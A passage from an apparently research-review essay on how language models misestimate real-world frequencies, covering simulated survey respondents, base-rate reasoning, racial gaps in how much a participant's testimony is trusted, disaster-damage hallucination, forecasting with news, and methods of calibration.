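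Chen and colleagues also found that in Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real one on American questions and 2.5 times on international ones. Some of this may be chance, because each question had only about 100 simulated respondents and small samples make groups look more different than they are. But chance can't explain the largest errors. On whether people or the government should be responsible for providing for everyone, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while the simulated ones differed by 74.

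A company or campaign that relied on such respondents could spend money on the wrong people. When the researchers used Sonnet's answers to pick the group with the most extreme views, they picked the wrong one in half of the American comparisons. The models were also no better at predicting individual answers than a simple table of what people with similar characteristics usually say.

### Do models also flatten groups?

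Other researchers report that models flatten groups, which sounds like the opposite result. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which simulated samples varied too little and either flattened or caricatured groups.

Part of the disagreement is about words, because "flattening" can mean too little variety within a group or too little difference between groups. Too little variety within groups can occur alongside exaggerated differences between them, as the last row of the table above shows. Bordalo and colleagues point out that people can hold an extreme view of a group's average while also underestimating how much its members vary.

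Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, found that simulated survey respondents gave less varied answers than real people. They had GPT-4.1 simulate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, using each person's answers to 258 earlier questions. They published its predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have memorized the results. The average variance of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 for the simulated residents and 0.10 for the real ones. For example, 85% of the simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of the real ones.

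The simulation correctly predicted which group would give higher answers on 86% of questions when comparing Black and white residents, and also on 86% when comparing city and county residents. It did no better than guessing for conservatives and liberals, though these two groups differed little on the mostly local questions. It predicted the size of the differences much less reliably.

A model can understate one group difference and exaggerate another on the same question, as one simulation did when predicting how long people had kept their windows open. City residents kept them open 0.41 standard deviations longer than county residents, but the simulation predicted a difference of only 0.07. It also predicted that Black residents would keep them open for 0.41 standard deviations less time than white residents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

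*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an extreme case of too little difference between groups. When the researchers replaced a simulated respondent's whole demographic identity, the model's answers changed by less than 2% of the size of its error. Race had the weakest effect. A model that barely responds to a description can't be exaggerating what the description implies, so this result conflicts with the benchmark of American and international surveys.

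The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, any of which could explain the conflict. Models may also rely too much on characteristics that people often write about in connection with a subject, such as politics and gender roles, and too little on others. That would fit the results so far, but a proper test would compare several characteristics using the same model and prompt.

### When should an answer match the statistics?

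Even when a model's estimate of the real rate is accurate, whether its answer should use that rate depends on the task. About 15% of American engineers are women.

| Task | Example | What the 15% implies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a rate | "What share of engineers are women?" | The answer should be about 15% |
| Depicting a person | "Write a story about an engineer" | A man and a woman are both acceptable |
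| Simulating a population | "Invent 1,000 typical American engineers" | About 150 should be women |
| Judging an individual | "Is this applicant a good engineer?" | Nothing, because it says nothing about how good female engineers are |

The case for matching the statistics is strongest when the user wants a rate or a realistic population. Someone who wants more women to become engineers needs to know how few there are now. Van der Linden and colleagues, whose audit of invented workers was described earlier, warn that making unequal occupations look balanced can hide deeper disparities.

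Some economists and psychologists also defend using group statistics to judge individuals, at least as sound reasoning. In the theory of *statistical discrimination*, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, an employer who knows little about an applicant rationally relies on the average for the applicant's group. The employer's beliefs are rational in the sense that they are accurate on average, but the applicant may still be treated unfairly.

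One objection is that repeating accurate statistics can entrench the inequality they describe. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that repeating the workforce's imbalances can make them seem natural, and that labor statistics describe the workforce rather than an ideal. They cite evidence that people are less likely to consider a career attainable if they don't see people like themselves in it. Arrow's theory suggests another way this could happen. If employers expect less from a group, its members gain less from training and so may get less of it, which makes the employers' belief true.

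This objection is a good reason not to make every fictional engineer a man, but it doesn't justify giving a false answer to someone who asks what share of engineers are men. That person would then know less about the inequality. Departing from the statistics can also mislead people about history, as when Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of people of color as Nazi soldiers.

A different objection is that people deserve to be judged as individuals, even when a generalization about their group is true. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1978, when it ruled that Los Angeles couldn't make female employees pay more than men into a pension fund. Women live longer on average, but the court held that this didn't justify treating each woman as if she would.

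This objection can't rule out every use of group statistics. A doctor who ignored a patient's age and sex would estimate breast cancer risk less accurately, to the patient's detriment. Using a group average is easier to defend when it helps the person it is applied to than when it denies that person a job. In both cases, good evidence about the individual makes the group average less important.

### Using a base rate and condemning it

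Vitali and Banaji (2026) report in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* that models can use a gender base rate and then condemn someone else for apparently doing the same. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Both models rated the man as more likely to be the pilot. When then told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control, the models raised their estimate of the chance that this person was the pilot, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

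After some unrelated questions, the models were told that a different man and woman had both performed surgery. A fictional person said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People in a 2019 experiment gave median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1, the lowest possible.

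A related test weakens the charge of hypocrisy. In at least 99% of its trials, the models' answer was that no nurses perform surgery. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be one, and the fictional person was wrong by the models' own figures.

If instead 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, learning that one of the two people has performed it multiplies that person's odds of being the doctor by 30. Before any mention of surgery, GPT-4o typically gave the man a 73% chance of being the doctor and the woman 27%. The new evidence would raise the chance to about 99% if the man had performed surgery and 92% if the woman had, shrinking the difference from 46 percentage points to 7.

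Vitali and Banaji's pilot studies give better evidence that the models rate such statements poorly even when they may be accurate. The models also judged someone harshly for saying that a man who had put out a fire was more likely to be a firefighter than a woman who had done so. Plenty of people who aren't firefighters put out fires, so the base rate could matter much more here than for surgery. People were less critical of this statement than of the one about doctors, but the models still rated it very low. A moral case could be made for calling the statement unfair, but calling it inaccurate confuses fairness with truth. However, the pilot studies didn't collect the models' own estimates, so they can't show that the models contradicted themselves.

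### Ignoring a trait or ignoring a person

A model that avoids using someone's race may also ignore what that person says. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested this with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model had to infer which urn someone was drawing from. It received the color of one chip and another participant's report of the color of a second. These reports were true 80% of the time, but the model was not told this and had to estimate the participant's reliability.

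Suppose one urn contains 70% red chips and the other 30%, and the two are equally likely before any draw. If reports are true 80% of the time, a report of a red chip should raise the probability of the mostly red urn from 50% to 62%. If the model puts the participant's reliability at exactly 50%, the report has no effect, and the researchers counted it as discarded.

The researchers changed only the description of the participant. They tested ten configurations, each a model paired with a reasoning setting. The table shows how often some of these configurations discarded reports.

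| | Participant described as Black | Participant described as white |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, high reasoning effort | 46% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, low effort | 34% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, low effort | 35% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5, both efforts | 0% | 0% |

The gap in the first row is very large, but language models don't all show it. It was reversed for GPT-5.6-terra, and the differences for Haiku and Sonnet could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 66% of sessions with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one.

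When GPT-5.6-luna at high effort did assess the participant, it rated Black participants slightly more reliable, with an average of 0.85 compared with 0.81 for white participants. A study that left out the discarded reports would conclude that the model favored Black participants. Counting the discarded reports as 0.5 reverses the order, with averages of 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants.

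Arnold and colleagues connect this to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls *testimonial injustice*, in which a speaker gets less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. They argue that here the cause is training meant to prevent prejudice. A model that has learned not to judge people by race can avoid doing so by ignoring the description, or by declining to assess the person at all. In some explanations, the model discarded the report right after a statement that race had played no part, which fits this account. But the researchers didn't compare the assistants with their base models, so they haven't shown that post-training is responsible.

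GPT-5.6-luna did worse when the researchers told it to treat the description as irrelevant and assess everyone in the same way. It discarded 63 to 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. Warning it that reports were sometimes inaccurate widened the racial gap at low effort from 21 to 35 percentage points.

Giving the model evidence about the individual worked better. In a longer version of the game, the researchers scored the model's reliability estimates over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. Most of the models trusted nobody at first. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. Scoring the estimates without revealing the truth didn't have this effect. In that condition, GPT-5.6-luna at low effort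 discarded nearly every report.

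## Do models overrate dramatic dangers and newsworthy outcomes?

News outlets cover homicide far more than more common causes of death such as stroke, so a model trained on newspapers might overestimate how common homicide is. Researchers have hardly tested this directly, and the closest studies give mixed results. Naming a place known for a disaster makes models report damage that isn't there, and news articles make small models overestimate the chance that events will happen. But models don't predict more escalation in the conflicts that get the most coverage, and they rate some dangers lower than people do.

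### The missing test

Few if any studies have asked models how many people die of each cause and compared the answers with both official counts and news coverage. Some benchmarks, such as *CogBias* (2026), cover the availability heuristic. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asks a model for the probability of an outcome, with and without first describing a recent example of it. This test measures the effect of an example in the prompt, so a model could do well on it even if it had learned a badly wrong murder rate from its training text.

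A better test could start with the 15 causes of death that Our World in Data compared with news coverage. Researchers would ask for the yearly deaths from each cause in a separate conversation, then fit

log(model's estimate) = a + b log(real deaths) + c log(mentions).

If a model's estimates matched the real figures, b would be 1 and c would be 0. If c is above zero, the model overrates causes that people write about more. A model that lacked the real figures and kept all its guesses near the middle would have a low b, but its c would still be about zero, so this error wouldn't look like an effect of the text.

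Accidents and stroke would be an especially useful pair because they killed similar numbers of Americans in 2023, but accidents got about 12 times as much coverage in the New York Times.

Fifteen causes of death are too few for a precise result, and models have probably memorized the national figures. The test should therefore include unpublished figures, such as deaths from each cause for unusual combinations of age, occupation and county. Researchers should also ask models to invent people who have died, then compare the causes of death in these samples with the models' stated estimates. At least one of the models tested should have public training text.

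### Places known for disasters

In the closest existing test, *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 27 models satellite images from 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. For each disaster, one image showed the area intact beforehand and another showed it damaged afterwards. The prompts differed only in a sentence that named a place and never mentioned a disaster.

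| Place named in the prompt | Intact images reported as damaged | Damaged images reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| A place not known for a disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place in the image | 12.6% | 72.7% |

The effect was much larger for some disasters. Naming the port of Beirut, where an explosion killed many people in 2020, raised the rate of false reports by 26 percentage points. Adding the disaster's date to the place name raised the average rate to 21.6%.

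Some of this is reasonable, because a model that knows an earthquake has hit a town should expect more damage there, and a place name alone doesn't reveal whether the image is from before or after the earthquake. When the researchers changed the date in the prompt, models that knew when the disasters had happened made no extra false reports for dates before them.

But the models gave this expectation too much weight compared with the image. They reported damage in 9.2% of responses to a plain grey image when the prompt included the place and date, compared with 0.8% when it didn't. The effect of naming the place tripled, from 5.6 to 16.9 percentage points, when an earlier image of the same intact area was shown next to the later one, even though this should have made it obvious that nothing had changed.

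The effect was larger for disasters that the models had more knowledge of. Across ten open models, its rank correlation was 0.55 with a measure of that knowledge, 0.26 with the death toll and 0.24 with the number of mentions in web text. Textual salience could still be the cause despite the low correlation with mentions, because a count of web pages only roughly reflects each model's training data, and mentions may increase the effect by adding to the model's knowledge.

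These errors could send help to the wrong place. In a simulation, the models had to send one rescue team to either an intact site or a damaged one. One site had the name of the disaster's location, and the other had an unrelated name. The models chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the location's name than when the damaged site did.

### Which neighborhoods seem dangerous?

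Models' beliefs about crime can be checked against official counts. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) asked seven models to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighborhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The ratings reflected real differences. In Chicago, their rank correlations with recorded violent crime ranged from −0.38 to −0.80, where −1 would mean that a model's ranking from safest to least safe exactly matched the order from least to most violent crime.

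In Los Angeles, however, all seven models also rated neighborhoods with more Hispanic residents as less safe than their crime rates and incomes justify. If two neighborhoods had the same crime rate and income, but one was 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini would rate the second 1.14 points lower. Telling this model how each neighborhood ranked for crime within its city did not remove the penalty. In Chicago, crime rates and the share of Black residents are too closely related for the study to separate their effects.

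Nguyen and Lin also counted how often each neighborhood's name appears in Dolma, the public corpus used to train the older OLMo models. Accounting for these counts did not reduce the penalty, so fame alone doesn't explain it. The training text could still be responsible, because a rarely mentioned neighborhood might appear almost entirely in crime reports. A better test would count how often each name appears near words for violent crime and compare that with the neighborhood's crime rate.

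### More coverage, fewer warnings

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) found that models underrated the most heavily covered conflicts, which they would have overrated if they just expected more violence wherever reporters paid more attention. Across 22 countries, the number of English-language news articles per violent event or protest ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Two models received only a country's name and a 30-day period, and predicted whether deaths from fighting would rise more than 30% above their recent level. The models' percentages in this table are calculated from the study's published scores.

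| | Seven countries with the least coverage per event | Four countries with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Periods in which deaths rose that much | 25% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rise | 100% | 29% |
| GPT-4o predicted a rise | 69% | 0% |

Both models greatly overestimated the risk in the countries with the least coverage, which include Somalia and South Sudan. This is possibly because English-language writers mention South Sudan mainly when writing about war, but mention Poland, one of the four countries with the most coverage per event, for many other reasons. The number of articles per event doesn't measure this difference.

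Nemkova concludes that the models categorize countries instead of forecasting. That fairly describes Llama's answers for the least-covered countries, but the prompt gave the models little other information. GPT-4o always answered "no" for the most-covered countries, which was right in 115 of 120 cases. It missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023, but escalations occurred in only about 4% of cases, and a yes-or-no answer can't express a risk that small.

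### Are models more fearful than people?

Models seem to express more concern than people about some dangers but not others. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models expressed far more concern than people about health, safety and moral risks. But in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks lower than people did, and the gap was larger for senior staff and specialists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that models' probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average, but suggested that the models' estimates of the total risk may have been too low. These studies compare models with people, who may also be wrong, so they can't show which estimates are closer to the real rates.

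A model may also exaggerate a danger because of how it interprets a word. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots to convert words such as "rare" and "common" into percentages.

| | European guidance on drug labels | Four chatbots, average | People, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 10% |
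| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1–10% | 36.2% | 58.7% |

A patient who reads on a European label that a side effect is "rare" and asks a chatbot what that means could get an answer at least 40 times too high. The chatbots' answers are closer to the everyday meaning of "rare", which would be appropriate if a friend had used the word. Because the error is about what the word means, a chatbot could make it even if it knew the drug's real side-effect rates.

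Models can also choose poor words for a probability they have been given. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found that nine models, including GPT-5.4, did not reliably use stronger words for higher probabilities. Asking for a number is therefore safer, though chatbots don't always give one. When Jackson and colleagues asked without insisting on a number, the four chatbots left it out in 31 to 94% of replies, more often when the condition was severe or the patient sounded anxious.

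### A risk with no base rate

Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction against past cases. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI researchers had answered the same question in a 2023 survey.

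| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0–70% | 3.5–15.8% |

Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published surveys, with some influence from post-training. As evidence, Kauk cites the models' close agreement and the 18% of their explanations that mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

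The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Each researcher in the survey gives one person's opinion, while a model has learned from the writing of many people. If every model reported roughly the average of its training text, the models would agree closely even if the writers disagreed widely. But the models might also agree because they reasoned independently from the same facts, or because 10% is a convenient round number for an uncertain estimate.

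The models' median was also twice the researchers' median but well below the researchers' mean, so the models weren't simply repeating the survey. They may instead reflect a wider range of writing, which could have its own reporting bias. People who think AI might destroy humanity have a strong reason to write about it and may do so more often than people who think the idea is silly, which would push the average published estimate above the average opinion. Kauk didn't count published estimates, so this is only a guess.

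More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one priced at $16. Kauk suggests that models do more than average what people have written, and that capable models' estimates might partly reflect knowledge of their own abilities. But expensive models may have learned more of the published debate. Newer models are generally more capable, yet they did not give higher estimates than older models at the same price. This is some evidence against the idea that models raise their estimates as they learn what they can do.

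Kauk proposes testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published ones out of the training text. A cheaper test would use risks whose true rate is known but whose published estimates are wrong. If models gave the published figure instead of the true one, the case that they repeat published estimates would be much stronger. Until such tests are done, the 10% figure is better evidence of what models have learned to say than of how dangerous AI is. It also can't be called an overestimate, because nobody knows the true risk.

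### Does reading the news improve a forecast?

In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), Lu and Zhang tested small models on 500 yes-or-no questions from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on future events. Only 15% of the answers turned out to be yes. For each question, a program searched a database of 17.4 million news articles for those collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, and each model summarized the ones it rated most relevant. The model then made five forecasts, and the researchers took the median.

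Forecasts averaged 0.20 with no retrieved articles and 0.46 with three to five. These averages probably come from different questions, and events that get more coverage may really be more likely to happen. The table compares runs on the same 500 questions, which avoids this problem.

| | Average forecast | Brier score | Part due to the average being too high | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without news | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
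| Qwen2.5-7B with news | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| Hermes-3-8B without news | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Hermes-3-8B with news | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| Always 15% | 0.15 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures with the formula

Brier score = (average forecast − share of yes outcomes)² + variance of (forecast − outcome).

For Qwen with news, the first term is (0.49 − 0.15)², or about 0.116. News made Qwen's Brier score worse by 0.091, and about nine-tenths of that came from the higher average forecast. Qwen became slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hermes shows the same pattern, so the articles contained useful information, but both models began to assign far too high a probability to yes.

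Reporting bias is a plausible cause. Journalists write about a company when someone thinks it might collapse, but they have little reason to write that a healthy company is still in business. A forecaster who treats every article about a possible collapse as evidence for it will expect too many collapses. But the models may also have treated any article on the subject as a reason to answer yes, regardless of its content. News can't be the only cause, since both models' forecasts were more than twice as high as they should have been even without news.

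These models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the strongest current models. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) comes closest. It tests four larger models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) on 150 questions, with and without up to ten news extracts published before the question was posted. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models.

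| | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News made little difference overall, with accuracy at 64% without it and 62% with it. GPT-5 was the only model whose total score improved, from 94 correct answers to 99, and it didn't get worse on any subject. Stronger models may therefore be better at using news, but a difference of five questions could easily be chance.

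Some of the errors are what reporting bias would produce. One question was whether American tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model correctly answered no, but it changed its answer to yes after reading headlines that said such a rise was likely. Another question was whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March. The news extracts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and is better known, and the model answered about the trucking show instead. Karkar and Chopra don't report how often each model answered yes, so their study can't show whether news generally pushed the models toward yes.

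An earlier study of armed conflict, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), also found little benefit from retrieval. GPT-4 predicted whether conflicts would escalate, ease or stay the same. Retrieval lowered its accuracy in four of five countries and made no difference in the fifth. But in three of the countries, retrieval improved GPT-4's average performance across the different kinds of outcome, with each kind counted equally, so accuracy alone makes retrieval look worse than it was.

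### Questions written from news articles

The way researchers choose questions can hide a forecaster's tendency to expect newsworthy events. Waiting for new events takes months, so researchers often write questions from old news articles and ask models to answer as if the outcome were still unknown. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the news mostly reports things that happened and rarely reports when something unsurprisingly didn't happen.

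Suppose 1,000 events could happen next year and 100 of them do. A researcher finds articles about 60 of those 100, but about only 18 of the 900 that didn't happen. The resulting 78 questions have 60 yes answers, or 77%, although the real rate is 10%. This is the reporting-rate formula again, with questions in place of mentions. These are the Brier scores of two forecasters who always give the same answer:

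| | On the 78 questions | On all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Always 77% | 0.18 | 0.54 |

On these questions, a forecaster that expects almost everything to happen scores well, while one with the right base rate scores very badly. Training a model on such questions would teach it to overestimate how often things happen. It would then do very badly on Lu and Zhang's questions, where only 15% of outcomes were yes.

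Questions written from news can also reveal the answer through their details. Paleka and colleagues found one that asks whether a body will be discovered in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, and even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The creators of such sets have tried adding altered versions of questions with the opposite outcome, which makes the answers more balanced but leaves the questions too specific.

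Questions that people wrote in advance can have a similar problem. If a researcher in 2024 keeps only questions that already have an answer, they can include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" only if the war has already started, because otherwise the question would still be open. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

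### Models and human forecasters

On Lu and Zhang's questions, prices on prediction platforms had a Brier score of 0.074, far better than either small model and better than always answering 15%. We can infer little from this about how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with people. Karkar and Chopra cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did worse than the combined forecasts of a human crowd, and later work that reports accuracy comparable to people's.

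Paleka and colleagues warn that claims that models forecast as well as people may be circular. Many test questions come from sites that publish human forecasts, so those forecasts may be in a model's training text or search results, and the model could match people by copying them. Searches limited to older pages can also reveal later events. A search for Wuhan limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about its virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

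A fair comparison would use questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, without showing the model human forecasts. Even then, a model can rank high in a single comparison by luck. If many questions depend on one election, a model that gives one candidate a 100% chance of winning will outscore a well-calibrated model that gives each candidate 50% about half the time. Researchers would need results from many unrelated events to tell which model forecasts better.

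## What brings a model's estimates closer to real frequencies?

Rewording a question is almost free, while retraining a model can be very expensive, so it makes sense to start with the least expensive methods. The nearly free ones help less than one might hope. The largest improvements come from letting a model look up the answer in a database or from correcting its estimates against known rates, and both need real data about something close to the question.

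Some methods make a model's answers more varied without making them more accurate. Suppose 10% of the workers in a job are women, and a model asked to invent 100 workers for that job produces 100 men. Women's share is 10 points too low. If a new prompt leads the model to invent 50 women and 50 men, the workers are more varied, but women's share is now 40 points too high. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) mentions one such technique, *verbalized sampling*, which asks for several answers and their probabilities in one reply so that the answers are less concentrated. Researchers who test these techniques need to compare the results with real shares, because the 50–50 split would count as a success on a measure of variety alone.

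### Asking for a rate

Asking a model for a rate instead of an example is the most useful change of wording. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested this on 92 questions from three surveys about health, politics and values. They scored how closely a model's distribution of answers matched people's, from 0 to 100. Their five main models averaged 64 when the distribution came from asking for a single answer five times, and 80 when the models were asked for a probability for every answer. Part of that gap comes from the small sample, because five answers can't show a spread of opinion precisely.

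Naming the group made little difference. Prompting the model to imagine being a particular kind of person gave averages of 64 and 81.

### Forecasting prompts

People who forecast well often start from how frequently similar events have happened. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether telling models to do the same helps. They gave four models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions with 38 different prompts. One prompt asked for the historical frequency of similar events before the details of the case. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score compared with a plain request for a probability. Negative numbers are improvements, and asterisks mark differences that were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

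| | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

The models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.23, so even the best prompts improved them by less than a tenth. The simpler analysis doesn't account for the same questions and models appearing many times, so its significant results are less trustworthy.

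The prompt about Bayesian reasoning moved forecasts further from 50%, to an average of 20 points away, compared with 13 for the plain request. Bolder forecasts tend to score worse when no better information justifies them. But a prompt to think step by step also made forecasts bolder and scored slightly better than the plain request, so boldness can't be the whole explanation.

In a second round, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the better prompts and added two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No combination reliably improved the scores, and a prompt written by experienced human forecasters made them worse. Asking for a base rate can help only if the model knows it, and questions about next week's share prices or temperatures may not have a useful base rate.

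### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by guessing again and averaging the two. Jhang tested a similar method on four models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Some problems gave a base rate and the reliability of some evidence, and asked for the resulting probability. Others asked for the overall rate in a mixture of two groups with different rates. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

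| What the prompt requested | Updating on evidence | Combining two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then a number | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

When models updated on evidence, asking them for weighted estimates doubled the error. The request must have led them to produce worse estimates, because the error changed by only 0.05 points when Jhang averaged the same estimates without their weights.

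The choice of prompt affects stronger models' accuracy less. In an earlier part of the study, where prompts stated all the numbers plainly, most models' direct answers were nearly exact, and asking for weighted estimates raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about one point. The details of a step-by-step prompt also matter. One that told models to write a starting estimate, an adjustment and a final estimate lowered the error of one 120-billion-parameter model from 24 to 17 points but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 16 to 25.

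All these problems supplied the base rate, so the study tested arithmetic and can't show whether several estimates would help a model that is unsure of a fact. The results support giving a model the base rate and asking it to work through the calculation, for example when a patient wants to know what a positive test means.

### Why did web search fail?

Web access does not always help a model with statistics it doesn't know. Plečko and colleagues let GPT-4.1 search the web for every question in 11 tasks from their benchmark of population statistics on which it had scored 0, and it still scored 0 on all of them.

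The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. Eight tasks asked how many people in a group had ever used marijuana, with each group defined by two or three characteristics such as education, sex and race. A search can easily find the national rate, but the rate for each combination may exist only in the survey's records, which the model would have to download and analyze. The scoring is also strict. Two of the tasks were about health insurance, which most Americans have, so always answering "yes" is a close guess, and a model has to be closer than that to score above 0. Because negative scores count as 0, GPT-4.1 could have improved on some tasks without its score changing.

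Search can also fail when the figure is easy to find. A program typically picks a few pages for the model to read, and the choice is slightly arbitrary, according to an explanation quoted in Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. An old forecast or a news story about one may come up before the official table. *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), reports that chatbots often gave plausible but wrong answers when asked for official figures. In one test, the researchers asked ten times for the same table of growth rates for seven large economies, according to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026).

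### Querying a database

The Fund's own system, also called StatGPT, uses a language model only to write a query and takes the number from an official database. *Knowing When to Ask* (2024) tested this approach with Data Commons, a large public collection of statistics. The researchers trained two small models to write a question, such as how many auto thefts there were in Palo Alto, next to every statistic in their answers. A program then identified the place and quantity and looked up the figure.

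| | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics compared | 366 | 114 |
| Database figure was right | 58% | 59% |
| Model's own figure was right | 5% | 17% |
| Both were wrong | 33% | 27% |

The database was far better than the models' memory, but about four in ten of its figures were still not right for the question. When a figure was wrong, the program had usually returned a related statistic, often because the database lacked the right one. Sometimes the model's question didn't describe the statistic properly. Most of the models' questions got no figure, mainly because of missing data. These models are from 2024, and newer ones probably write better questions, but they still can't retrieve figures that the database doesn't have.

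In *Data Facts* (2026), models that queried a database containing the answers got all 420 questions right, compared with 35% from memory. The researchers chose questions that models couldn't reliably answer from memory, so the gap isn't typical.

A model may also fail to use the data it has. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) gave models a chemistry simulator that wrote long reports. When the models saw only a report's table of contents, they sometimes never opened the report and answered from a shorter file of their own. Telling them that the report was authoritative stopped this, and GPT-5.2 became as accurate as when the whole report was in its prompt. Chemistry simulations are very different from population statistics, but a similar instruction would be easy to add to a system that looks up those statistics.

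### Adding a few real records

If nobody has published a rate, a researcher may still be able to collect a small sample. The standard way to combine the sample's estimate with a model's is to weight each by 1 divided by its squared uncertainty. Suppose a model estimates that the average body weight in a group is 90 kilograms, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 3, and a small sample gives 84 kilograms, with an uncertainty of 6. The model's estimate counts four times as much as the sample's, so the combined estimate is (4 × 90 + 84) / 5, or 88.8 kilograms.

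Combining a model's estimate with records goes wrong if the model is overconfident, because its estimate then gets too much weight. Renda and colleagues found overconfidence in their health and company data, and underconfidence in their salary data. The combined estimates were still usually closer to the truth than the records alone. In the health data, the benefit had disappeared by 30 records, when the combined estimate was closer only half the time. With 30 companies, it was closer 82% of the time.

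### Correcting estimates against known rates

A model that makes the same kind of error on many rates can be corrected without retraining. Let p be a real rate and m the model's estimate of it. Someone with a set of known rates can fit

log(m / (1 − m)) = a + b log(p / (1 − p)),

which is the regression from the audit of invented workers with a different starting point. Here a measures a general tendency to estimate too high or too low, and b measures exaggeration. For a new estimate m, they can then solve for the real rate:

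log(p / (1 − p)) = (log(m / (1 − m)) − a) / b.

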